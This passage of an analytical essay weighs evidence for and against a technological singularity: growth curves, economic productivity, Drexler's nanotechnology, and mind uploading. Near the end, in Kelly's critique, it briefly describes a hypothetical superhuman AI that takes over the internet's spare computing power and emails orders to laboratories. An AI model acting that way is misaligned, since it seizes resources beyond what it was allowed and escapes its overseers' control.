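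Modis suggested that the knee might be the point where an S-curve starts to fall below its exponential, in which case only about a tenfold increase remains. That figure depends on when the gap becomes noticeable. In the table, the ceiling is 31 times the level at year 10 but only six times the level at year 15. The figure also assumes that growth has already reached this point, which early data can't establish.

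Modis thought some trends were already slowing. He wrote in 2012 that the number of internet users had stopped growing "for the time being", but the number has more than doubled since, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. He had a stronger case with US economic output, which had fallen below its old exponential path. He also thought societies tend to restrain runaway trends, as they did with deaths from car accidents.

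In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil repeated that new methods of computing replace old ones, and added that physics left room for computing to improve by a further factor of trillions. Modis had already argued in the chapter that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Both agree that growth has a ceiling. Vinge, who also replied, asked the more useful question of how much computation and software superhuman intelligence needs. If that amount is below the ceiling, growth will level off too late to prevent a singularity.

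Kurzweil also dismissed the evidence about output, saying that GDP is not an information technology and has "nothing to do with my thesis". But his 2005 book counted "the size of the economy" among the things that accelerate. If he withdraws that claim, he can't use past economic growth to support his thesis.

### Are the next milestones late?

Modis proposed testing the exponential pattern by checking whether new milestones arrived when it predicted. He wrote in 2012 that if the pattern continued, 2025 would contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century, and that some milestones were already overdue. In a 2021 article, he counted no new milestones as important as the internet, DNA, the transistor or nuclear energy in the previous twenty years, although the pattern implied five.

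Korotayev's curve is less demanding, but after the milestone that Modis dates to 1995, it still puts others at about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A determined supporter could cite the breakthrough in deep learning in 2012 and AlphaFold in 2020. Schmidhuber, who in 2006 expected the next radical change in computing by 2015, could also cite deep learning. Whether these developments rank with the transistor is a matter of opinion, and people often recognise a milestone only decades later. Modis's count is therefore weak evidence, for the same reason that Kurzweil's chart is.

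### Counting inventions

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US naval research centre, tried to avoid the problem by counting many more events. In a 2005 paper he took more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By this measure, innovation peaked in 1873 and had been falling since. US patents per head peaked around 1915. He expected the rate of innovation per person to return to its medieval level in the 2020s.

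His measure still depends on an editor's choice of 7,000 innovations, and editors have had less time to recognise the importance of recent ones. Modern inventions also tend to become parts of larger systems, where they are easily overlooked. A reference book might list the jet engine as one innovation but omit hundreds of later changes that made jet engines quieter and more efficient.

Dividing by world population creates a different problem. If the number of inventions per year doubles while the population triples, Huebner's measure falls by a third, although people are getting new technology twice as fast. For the singularity debate, the total matters at least as much as the rate per person. The rate per person is relevant to a separate dispute about whether each researcher achieves less than before.

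More recent patent figures also weaken his argument. US residents received about 50 patents per 100,000 people in 2019, compared with about 40 in 1915. This doesn't prove that Americans have become more inventive, because the law now allows patents on much software and companies patent defensively. But if patent rates are a poor measure of invention, the earlier fall is also weak evidence that invention slowed.

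### One grandmother's lifetime

Nordmann rejected the idea of acceleration by comparing lifetimes. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, most vaccines, nuclear power and the computer. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had mainly seen the spread of information technology and the contraceptive pill. He added that people had walked on the Moon, "with little to come of it".

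Readers replied with lists of their own. One wrote that he had begun by agreeing with Nordmann, but then thought of more and more changes since 1957, from heart pacemakers and container shipping to satellite navigation. Another noticed that the timeline printed with the essay showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. Nordmann's comparison depends on which examples he chose, just as much as Kurzweil's chart does, but his bias would run the other way, because people may take for granted the changes they have lived through.

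The one number he gave was an 80% fall in child mortality in industrialised countries during his grandmother's life. But child mortality also fell by about 80% in the United States between 1960 and 2020, from about 30 deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births to between six and seven. In percentage terms progress hardly slowed, but the later fall saved far fewer children because there were far fewer deaths left to prevent. People might reasonably disagree about whether to measure progress by the percentage fall or by the number of children saved.

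Kurzweil's better evidence about everyday life is that people have adopted newer technologies faster. By his figures, a quarter of Americans had a telephone 35 years after its introduction, a television after 26, a mobile phone after 13 and access to the Web after 7. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and also found that countries adopted newer ones sooner. AI seems to continue the pattern. The Pew Research Center found that 23% of US adults had used ChatGPT by February 2024, fifteen months after its release.

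This trend depends less on anyone's choice of historic events, though someone still has to decide when each technology began. However, it measures how fast products spread, not how much they change people's lives. Telephone companies had to run a wire to every house, whereas ChatGPT reached people through computers, phones and networks they already had.

### The population that was due to become infinite

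Population is a much better test of accelerating trends than milestones, because demographers can count people without judging their importance. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* suggests that population growth might also explain part of the milestone pattern, since more people have more ideas.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to about two dozen estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

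population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth with k very close to 1, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population. The formula reaches infinity on the date in the title, von Foerster's birthday.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
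| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years after publication, the formula underestimated the world's population. Someone checking it in 1990 could have concluded that doomsday would come slightly early. But the growth rate had already peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s. By 2000, the formula implied growth of 3.7% a year, while the actual rate was less than 1.5%. In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people, and the population is growing by less than 1% a year.

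The break from the curve happened because people chose to have smaller families, not because of famine or lack of space. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have slightly more than two now. Families became smaller because, as countries grew richer, more children survived, more girls went to school and more couples used contraception, none of which the curve took into account.

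The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why the old trend had lasted so long. In a poor farming society, a better technique produces more food, which lets more people survive. More people have more ideas, which produce better techniques. Kremer found that population growth had been roughly proportional to population for most of history. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago. By 1500 the largest region (Europe, Asia and Africa together) had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia, with tiny Tasmania far behind. So the feedback loop was probably real, and it ended when greater wealth stopped leading to more people.

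### Growth modes and hyperbolas

Estimates of world output show a similar pattern. The economic historian Angus Maddison calculated these growth rates, except the one for the last period, which is a rough figure from International Monetary Fund data.

| Period | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 75 years |
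| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| 2001–2024 | about 3.5% | 20 years |

Output growth accelerated enormously over the millennium, but it has been slower since 1973 than in the quarter-century before. Proponents can find support in the table as a whole, and sceptics in its most recent periods.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sees economic history as a series of periods of steady exponential growth, with sudden jumps in the growth rate between them. In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he estimated that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The jump to farming made growth nearly 280 times as fast, and the jump to industry made it 60 times as fast. Another jump of similar size would make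 the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause of such a jump.

On this view, a long period of constant growth is no evidence against a coming jump, because the farming economy also grew steadily until industry arrived. But two jumps are a very small sample, and the figures for hunters are based on guesses about their population. Hanson himself wrote in an earlier paper that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

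David Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single hyperbolic process to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. His 2020 model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures. In the median one, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman, who did not believe output could become infinite, took the result as a sign that the world economy might be less stable than a century or two of fairly steady growth makes it look. He also showed that adding natural resources to the model could turn the explosion into a collapse.

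Recent growth fits the model badly. Roodman estimated k at roughly a half. A smooth hyperbola with that k that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 7% a year in 2019, but the economy grew less than 3%. The model's random shocks allow for some shortfall, but this one has lasted for decades. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that the ancient figures are too unreliable to reveal a steady hyperbola. They might fit equally well with thousands of years of slow growth and one big change around the Industrial Revolution.

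Proponents have a good reply to the slowdown. Richer people stopped having more children, so extra output no longer led to extra minds, and the feedback loop between them ended. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that advanced AI could restore that link, because a company can spend its profits on more computers and run more AI workers. I find this a much better reason to take hyperbolic growth seriously than the fitted curve. But it depends on AI that can replace people across most kinds of research and work, so the historical record supports the argument only if such AI arrives.

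### The slowdown since 1970

The US economist Robert Gordon thinks the fastest growth is over. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculated that output per hour of work in the United States rose 1.5% a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. In his account, electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed almost every part of life between 1870 and 1970, and many of those changes can happen only once. Computers revived growth, but only from about 1994 to 2004.

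Nordmann had warned against treating economic growth as technological progress, since new markets and a finer division of labour also raise output. Gordon partly addressed this by estimating the growth left after accounting for extra capital and better-educated workers. That remainder, which economists often use as a rough measure of innovation, was almost 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 0.4% a year from 2004 to 2014.

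One objection is that GDP misses much of what computers provide, because people pay nothing for a web search or an online map. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, checked in 2017 whether this could explain the US slowdown after 2004. Estimates of the value of free digital services covered at most about a third of the missing output. GDP also missed a great deal in the years Gordon considers best, including much of the value of antibiotics, which cost very little and could save a life.

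Gordon's forecast of continued slow growth is less well supported than his account of past growth. US output per hour grew almost 2% a year from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2025, up from about 1.5% in the previous business cycle but still well below the rate from 1920 to 1970.

### Fast computing in a slow economy

William Nordhaus, a Nobel prize-winning economist at Yale, found in a 2007 study that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since the days of manual calculation, depending on the measure. Most of this improvement came after a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. Computing has therefore grown enormously over many decades, but recent prices have not fallen as fast as Kurzweil's double exponential requires. Nordhaus has also measured the economy as a whole, where growth in output per hour rose and then fell over the same decades.

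Computing can improve rapidly without accelerating the whole economy, because a technology's effect on total growth depends on its share of the economy. If computing makes up 3% of spending and becomes 40% more productive each year, it adds about 1.2 percentage points to growth. If people spend a smaller share of their money on computing as prices fall, that contribution shrinks, even if chips keep improving quickly. Cheaper computing can make the whole economy accelerate only if its share rises.

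Production sets a similar condition. Suppose an economy uses equal amounts of computing and human labour, and then computing becomes 100 times as plentiful. If computing can easily replace labour, output might rise about 30-fold. If the two mostly need each other, output might not even double, because human labour becomes the bottleneck. (These figures use a standard production function with elasticities of substitution of 2 and 0.5.)

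Nordhaus turned these conditions into tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. The main results, mostly from US data, were as follows.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards information goods as they get cheaper | No general shift |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it slowed |
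| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Rising, but slowly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, but slowly |
| Wage growth speeds up | No, it slowed |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. Even if the two favourable trends continued, he thought the economy would need roughly another century to reach it.

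Both of those trends have since strengthened. The share of US business income that went to workers fell in 2025 to its lowest level since the government's series began in 1947. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of US GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the boost to the US economy, since companies imported much of the equipment. Total output still grew at an annual rate of less than 2%. So far the investment boom shows that companies expect AI to be extremely valuable. Productivity growth is the more important test, and one or two good years would not be enough, since the revival of the 1990s lasted a decade and then faded.

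Nordhaus's tests can also miss a sudden change, because they detect a gradual approach in which computing takes over a growing part of the economy and the statistics show it years in advance. If AI could not replace most researchers until shortly before it could replace nearly all of them, the tests would give little warning. Their results are good evidence that ordinary computing has not been pushing the economy towards a singularity, but much weaker evidence about Good's machine that designs better machines, which nobody had built in the years his data cover.

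## Reliance on technologies that nobody can yet build

Besides Good's machine that designs better machines, Kurzweil relies on two other technologies that nobody can yet build. Molecular nanotechnology would build products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines, and mind uploading would copy a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The British physicist Richard Jones made fun of molecular nanotechnology in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, which appeared in the same IEEE Spectrum report as Nordmann's essay. As he described them, enthusiasts expected this one technology to end scarcity, death and the body's imperfections.

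### What makes a technology a magic wand

Some critics say that singularity forecasts rely on magic-wand technologies, which remove every obstacle in the story while the forecaster leaves open how they work, what they cost and what they cannot do. In Kurzweil's forecast, for instance, nanobots repair the body cell by cell, read out the contents of the brain and put people into virtual reality. The critics object that a writer who can give such machines any ability he needs could use them to support almost any forecast, so his story is no evidence about what will happen. This objection does not assume that the machines are impossible.

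Plenty of respectable engineering projects also rely on things that nobody has built. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

- Has anyone described the mechanism in enough detail for a critic to find a specific mistake?
- Does the description imply that some things are beyond the technology?
- Are there smaller results along the way that a laboratory could try to produce and fail?
- Has anyone measured how fast those results are arriving, and at what cost?

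Fusion power does well on these questions. Physicists have known since the 1950s roughly how hot and dense the fuel must be and how long it must hold together. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but there are still no fusion power stations. A technology can be well specified and still arrive decades late, or never, and only the fourth question has much to do with when it will arrive. The answers for an engineer's design can also differ from those for a forecast based on it.

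### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's fingers

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made the technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992). The Harvard chemist George Whitesides complained that "assembler", Drexler's word for a machine that builds with molecules, was only a name for something nobody knew how to build.

Drexler had said a good deal about how to do it, though. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift until they collide, and chemists control the product by choosing ingredients that react only in the right places. Drexler proposed holding a reactive molecule on the end of a tiny arm and pressing it against the exact spot where it should react. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) shows one of Drexler's designs for adding carbon to a workpiece. The arm pushes a reactive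 carbon group into a strained bond, twists it a quarter turn to break one of the two bonds still holding it to the arm, and pulls away to break the other. Computers would direct many such arms inside a desktop factory, conveyors would bring the molecules, and larger arms would join small parts into bigger ones.

Drexler expected these arms to complete about a million steps a second. A gram of carbon contains 5 × 10²² atoms, so one arm that placed an atom with each step would take 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. Making it in an hour would take about 14 trillion arms. Drexler's factories would therefore have to be able to build more factories.

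Drexler's best-known critic was the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Smalley wrote in 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", in a passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. He argued that the fingers would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms themselves and there would not be room for enough of them around a reaction. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might not come off the finger that held it.

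Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. An enzyme brings whole molecules together without gripping each atom, and the atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He argued that enzymes work only in water and that nobody can use them to make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, since the arms would control which molecules met. In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions an arm could reliably control would probably be "a very, very short list".

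Smalley was wrong that the chemistry needs water. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes also work in organic solvents, and manufacturers already grow diamond from hot gas. He also took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as silent agreement, which doesn't follow. His point about the short list is much stronger. Drexler had calculations that suggested otherwise, but only experiments can show how long the list is.

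The New Atlantis (2004) concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. The scientist Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy (2014) that it appeared to be compatible in principle with the known laws of physics. But something can be physically possible, like a railway tunnel under the Atlantic, and still be impractical to build.

### Heat, sticky surfaces and thick water

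Jones's objections are harder to answer than Smalley's because he accepts that molecular machines are possible, since every living cell is full of them. He argues that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from cells by trying to shrink mechanical engineering, with its gears and bearings, to a scale where different physics dominates.

Heat keeps every molecule jiggling, which physicists call Brownian motion when they see its effect on small particles in a liquid. A part held in place by a spring of stiffness s typically wobbles by

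√(kT/s)

where kT, the scale of thermal energy, is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the wobble is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. If the part is a hundred times softer, the wobble is 0.2 nanometres and the arm can easily miss its atom. This is why proponents look for the stiffest materials they can find. But if a machine has a hundred parts in a row, each with the higher stiffness, the far end also wobbles by 0.2 nanometres. Drexler calculated that the tip of a single arm could be steady enough. Jones wanted the same shown for a complex machine, including its supports, which simulations had simply nailed down.

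Surfaces matter more as things shrink. A machine a thousand times smaller has a thousand times as much surface relative to its volume, so forces that engineers usually ignore can make its parts stick together. In the body, proteins also cling to almost any surface. For something the size of a bacterium moving through water, viscosity matters far more than momentum. A human swimmer who stops kicking glides for a metre or two, while a bacterium that stops swimming comes to rest within less than the width of an atom.

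Cells exploit these conditions. Their molecules assemble themselves because Brownian motion keeps bringing them together, and they do work by changing shape, which a stiff part cannot do. Some of the physical problems would be much smaller for a desktop factory, which would work in a vacuum without water or proteins, than for a medical nanobot, but Kurzweil's forecast depends on the nanobot.

In 2005 Jones turned his doubts into a research programme, Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (Soft Machines is his blog).

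| Problem | What Jones asked for |
|---|---|
| Tiny diamond parts may rearrange their surfaces, sometimes into graphite | Quantum calculations for specific parts |
| Heat makes every part flex | Simulations of a complex machine whose supports flex too |
| Friction may turn the machine's motion into heat | Simulations of moving parts, informed by recent experiments |
| Drexler's electric motor exists only in outline | A design worked out atom by atom and tested |
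| The sealed interior must admit useful molecules and keep out water and oxygen | A rigid valve that never admits the wrong molecule |
| Nobody has a path from today's tools to the first assembler | Laboratory work on moving atoms, and a concrete plan |

### "Research challenges, not showstoppers"

Robert Freitas, who wrote a technical series on medical nanorobots, and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle replied to Jones's IEEE Spectrum article that several of his points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones went through their reply line by line in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle* (Soft Machines) and answered that this was a matter of opinion until the show had started.

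Freitas and Merkle said that a nanobot's gears would sit inside a sealed housing, safe from anything in the blood that might jam them. Jones pointed out that a computer chip can be sealed because only electrical signals have to cross the boundary, whereas a medical nanobot has to take in and release molecules. If its valve admitted a million molecules a second and made one mistake in a billion, an unwanted molecule would get in about every 17 minutes, and a single oxygen molecule in the wrong place could damage the machinery. Biological pumps make far more mistakes than that, but cells can tolerate them.

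Jones was less convincing on research effort. Freitas and Merkle wrote that there had been "zero years" of intense research on diamond machinery. He replied that both men had worked on it professionally and that more than 1,300 papers had cited a 1990 experiment in moving atoms. But two researchers are hardly an intense programme, and most of those papers had other aims. Jones also conceded that none of his objections proved the machines impossible, though he added that being physically possible does not make something likely, let alone inevitable.

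Freitas and Merkle's best defence against the magic-wand charge is their Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. It includes Jones's criticisms and adds many more problems. The first experiments it lists are to pull a single hydrogen atom off a surface by mechanical force alone, to put one on, and to place a pair of carbon atoms, all preferably on diamond. The next goals are to do two such steps in a row at the same spot and, later, to build a three-dimensional structure. It also specifies a positioning system that can return to within 0.05 nanometres of the same place after travelling a thousandth of a millimetre.

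A laboratory could fail at any of these tasks, so Drexler's factory is a specified engineering goal by the first three questions, but it does badly on the fourth. When Senator Al Gore asked at a 1992 hearing what to expect by 2010, Drexler said that he could calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then gave his usual answer, that fifteen years would not be surprising for major applications.

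Kurzweil's prediction about nanobots has weaker support. He predicted that by about 2030 they would provide completely convincing virtual reality from inside the brain, and cited research in which electronics supposedly exchanged signals with neurons without touching them. Jones looked up two of the references. In one, the neurons had to grow directly on top of the transistors, in a flat layer outside any brain. In the other, researchers had attached tiny semiconductor crystals to neurons and only suggested that future devices might control them. Neither paper described a mechanism for what Kurzweil predicted.

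### What people can build atom by atom

Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology in about 2025. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), he predicted that by the 2020s it would help to overcome poverty, pollution and disease. Twenty years after Kurzweil's book, Jones's *The slow road to digital matter*, published on Soft Machines, calls the technology "largely unrealised" and finds little progress on the six challenges. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) also describes the field as in its early stages and mostly confined to specialised uses.

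Researchers can already manipulate single atoms. IBM scientists spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms in 1990, and in 2016 a team in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by moving individual chlorine atoms. In December 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an eleven-qubit quantum processor based on phosphorus atoms placed in silicon with nearly atomic precision. Barrera and colleagues (2025) used a reactive molecule on a silicon surface to pull hydrogen atoms off the tip of a scanning microscope, which is close to the first item on Freitas and Merkle's list. But in published work up to 2026, nobody seems to have built a three-dimensional diamond part in this way, let alone a machine that makes such parts.

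The approach Jones prefers has produced more useful products. Chemists have designed strands of DNA that fold themselves into chosen shapes, and Ben Feringa shared a Nobel prize in 2016 for work on molecular motors. The Covid vaccines from Moderna and BioNTech deliver their RNA in tiny fatty particles that assemble themselves. None of these is a general-purpose builder. They suggest that molecular machines will spread through medicine and manufacturing one application at a time, which would be very valuable but would not end scarcity.

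Proponents often blame the slow progress on a scientific establishment that preferred to fund conventional work. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* agrees that relatively little money goes into the field. Jones replies that American professors could not have stopped China from developing an easy and immensely powerful technology. This counts against the technology being easy, but a hard technology could still be neglected everywhere. Neglect would also make the lack of results weaker evidence that the machines can't work. But it doesn't help Kurzweil's timetable, because an underfunded technology is unlikely to arrive on schedule.

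### What uploading a mind would take

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided mind uploading into three stages in a 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: scanning the brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer.

The best current way to scan a brain's wiring is to preserve the tissue, cut it into slices far thinner than a hair, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every branch of every neuron from one slice to the next. The process destroys the brain. Kurzweil hopes instead to send nanobots through the capillaries of a living brain, so his version of uploading requires working molecular nanotechnology.

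In 2024 the FlyWire consortium used this method to publish a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, and in 2025 the MICrONS consortium published one of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand. The table gives approximate figures for both, with the much older map of a roundworm for comparison.

| What researchers have mapped | Neurons | Connections (synapses) | Human brain has this many times more neurons |
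|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | 302 | 7,000 | 280 million |
| Adult fruit fly brain, 2024 | 140,000 | 50 million | 610,000 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | 84,000 | 500 million | 1 million |
| Human brain, not yet mapped | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1 |

The images of the cubic millimetre of mouse tissue take up 1,600 terabytes. A human brain has a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres, so images of it at the same resolution would take up about two billion terabytes. Correcting the software's mistakes in the fly map took an estimated 33 years of human labour. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million years, although better software should reduce that enormously.

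Extrapolating from past brain maps does not help predict when the first human map will be finished. Going from the worm to the adult fly took 38 years, so the number of neurons mapped doubled every 4.3 years on average. At that rate, the first human map would come in about 2107. But another team mapped a fruit fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons, in 2023, only a year before the adult fly map. Extrapolating from those two maps would predict a human map by 2028.

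### From a wiring map to a working brain

A wiring map shows which neurons are connected, but a modeller also needs to know how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how quickly each neuron responds. Chemicals such as dopamine spread through the tissue and change the behaviour of whole circuits without altering their wiring. The map also records the connections at only one moment, and a brain changes them as it learns.

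A wiring diagram can leave out much of what is needed to simulate a nervous system. Researchers have had the roundworm's diagram for about forty years, yet nobody has built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The worm has only 302 neurons, so size and computing power can't be the problem.

Simulating a fly's brain has worked better than a sceptic might expect. Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated almost all of it using the wiring, predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and one very simple model for every neuron. By stimulating the simulated cells that taste sugar, they correctly predicted which neurons help start feeding in real flies. The wiring evidently determines much of what a circuit does. But the simulated fly cannot learn, and predicting a feeding reflex is much easier than reproducing an animal's whole behaviour.

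As with Myers's unique neurons, the missing details matter most for copying a particular person. Someone building a mind that didn't have to match anyone's could fill the gaps with typical values, or train the model until it behaved sensibly. Philosophers dispute whether even a perfect copy would be the same person, but this matters much less to a company that wants a thousand copies of a good engineer than to someone who hopes to live forever.

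### How much detail is enough

In a Soft Machines review of *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy of uploaded minds, Jones argues that nearly all estimates of what an upload needs are far too low. He thinks that the brain's basic unit of computation is the molecule, and that Kurzweil's comparison of neuron counts with transistor counts is therefore wrong by several orders of magnitude.

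His main argument is that we can't assume the brain has a level above its molecules at which a simple description is accurate enough. A computer chip can be simulated without tracking its electrons because engineers designed it so that everything above the transistors can be described in ones and zeros. The brain evolved, and nothing required evolution to keep its levels separate. Its hardware and software are not separate either, because learning physically alters the tissue. A working upload would therefore need an accurate molecular model of how the brain develops and changes, as well as a snapshot of its present state.

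Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing requirements of different levels of detail. The last column shows how much longer each level would take to become affordable than the simplest one if computing power per dollar kept doubling every 1.7 years, the rate Epoch AI found for recent AI chips.

| What the model includes | Calculations per second | Extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that fire | 10¹⁸ | 0 |
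| Electrical activity in each part of each neuron | 10²² | 23 |
| Concentrations of the chemicals involved as well | 10²⁵ | 40 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 141 |

The largest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2022. No ordinary computer could reach the 10⁴³ per second in the last row. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and even if each calculation erased only one bit, running that many at room temperature would take more than 100,000 times the power the Earth receives from the Sun.

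The usual reply is that a brain cannot depend on what each molecule does. Single molecules behave randomly, yet people remember their names for decades, so something in the brain must average out the randomness. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients wake up with their memories, which suggests that long-term memory lies in fairly stable structures. Most experts at the workshop behind the 2008 report expected one of the first three levels to be enough.

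This seems a good reason to reject the last row, but it doesn't settle which averages a modeller should keep. For example, a synapse may become stronger because certain proteins change in number or arrangement, and an electron microscope image shows such changes only indirectly. So even if Jones is wrong that every molecule is needed, Jones could be right that a map of neurons and synapses leaves out too much.

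The Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco replies differently in his *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones* (2016). He argues that if a mind needs some special property of living tissue, engineers will have to make a material with that property. This reply resembles the answer to Penrose's quantum argument, and it keeps uploading possible in principle. But it relies on an unknown material defined only as having whatever properties turn out to be necessary, and nobody could estimate when that material will arrive.

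Prisco and Jones disagree much less about when uploading might arrive. Jones is certain that nobody now alive will be uploaded, though he suggests only very tentatively that uploading may be impossible in principle. Prisco thinks it is very unlikely to arrive in time for anyone now alive, and hopes it will come in the lifetime of his generation's grandchildren or their grandchildren. There is little reason to trust Kurzweil's timetable when both a committed proponent and a leading critic reject it.

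### What survives if both technologies fail

Kurzweil's version of the singularity relies on nanobots in the brain to merge people with their machines, so it would fail if the nanobots could not be built. Surgeons can implant electrodes instead, and these let paralysed people communicate, but they do not make anyone cleverer.

If nobody could simulate a human brain, Hanson's economy of uploaded minds would fail, because he expects brain copies to do the work and doubts that programmers will write a general AI by hand. Chalmers would lose his best argument for human-level AI, which relies on brain simulation, but developers might still reach that level by training neural networks.

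Good's intelligence explosion does not depend on either technology, since AI systems could begin it by improving their own software. Vinge's first route, intelligent computers, does not depend on them either. Jones seems to accept something like this, since he remarks in Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)* that many critics attack beliefs that tend to accompany the singularity rather than the singularity itself, and that his own main target is Drexler's mechanical nanotechnology.

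Some proponents now expect superhuman AI to invent the missing technologies. That reverses part of Kurzweil's original argument, in which nanobots would scan the brain and help people build the AI. The new order makes more sense as a forecast, because nanotechnology becomes a possible result of the singularity instead of a prerequisite. But it also means that people have to build superhuman AI without these technologies before anyone can count on having them.

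An intelligence explosion confined to software would not bring the eternal life or material abundance that Kurzweil promises. Jones argues that only radical nanotechnology could turn machine superintelligence into control over the physical world. That goes too far, since a very capable AI could also work through existing laboratories, factories and robots, though their speed would then limit its progress.

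## What greater intelligence could and could not do

Some sceptics complain that proponents describe a machine cleverer than people and then assume that it will cure ageing, invent nanotechnology and design its own successors. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Pinker also pointed out that imagining something doesn't make it likely, and listed futures he had heard about as a child, including domed cities and nuclear-powered cars.

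Few proponents would defend the view Pinker attacked. Kurzweil calls hardware necessary but not sufficient, and Chalmers thought software was the bigger obstacle. The dispute is about what a machine with much better software could do, and how soon.

### Kelly's "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, Kelly objects to the belief that a mind can solve any problem just by thinking about it cleverly enough. He imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" happens the next day. He is mocking a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how artificial proteins fold, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later has a device that can build nanotechnology.

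Kelly accepts that such an AI may well exist by 2045 and that it would speed up science. But he argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary data aren't in them. Someone has to do the experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations can run fast, but researchers have to test them against the real thing, which runs at its own speed.

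The protein part of the scenario has partly come true, and the result supports both sides. AlphaFold can predict in minutes a structure that might take a laboratory months or years to measure. But it can do this only because its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent half a century collecting.

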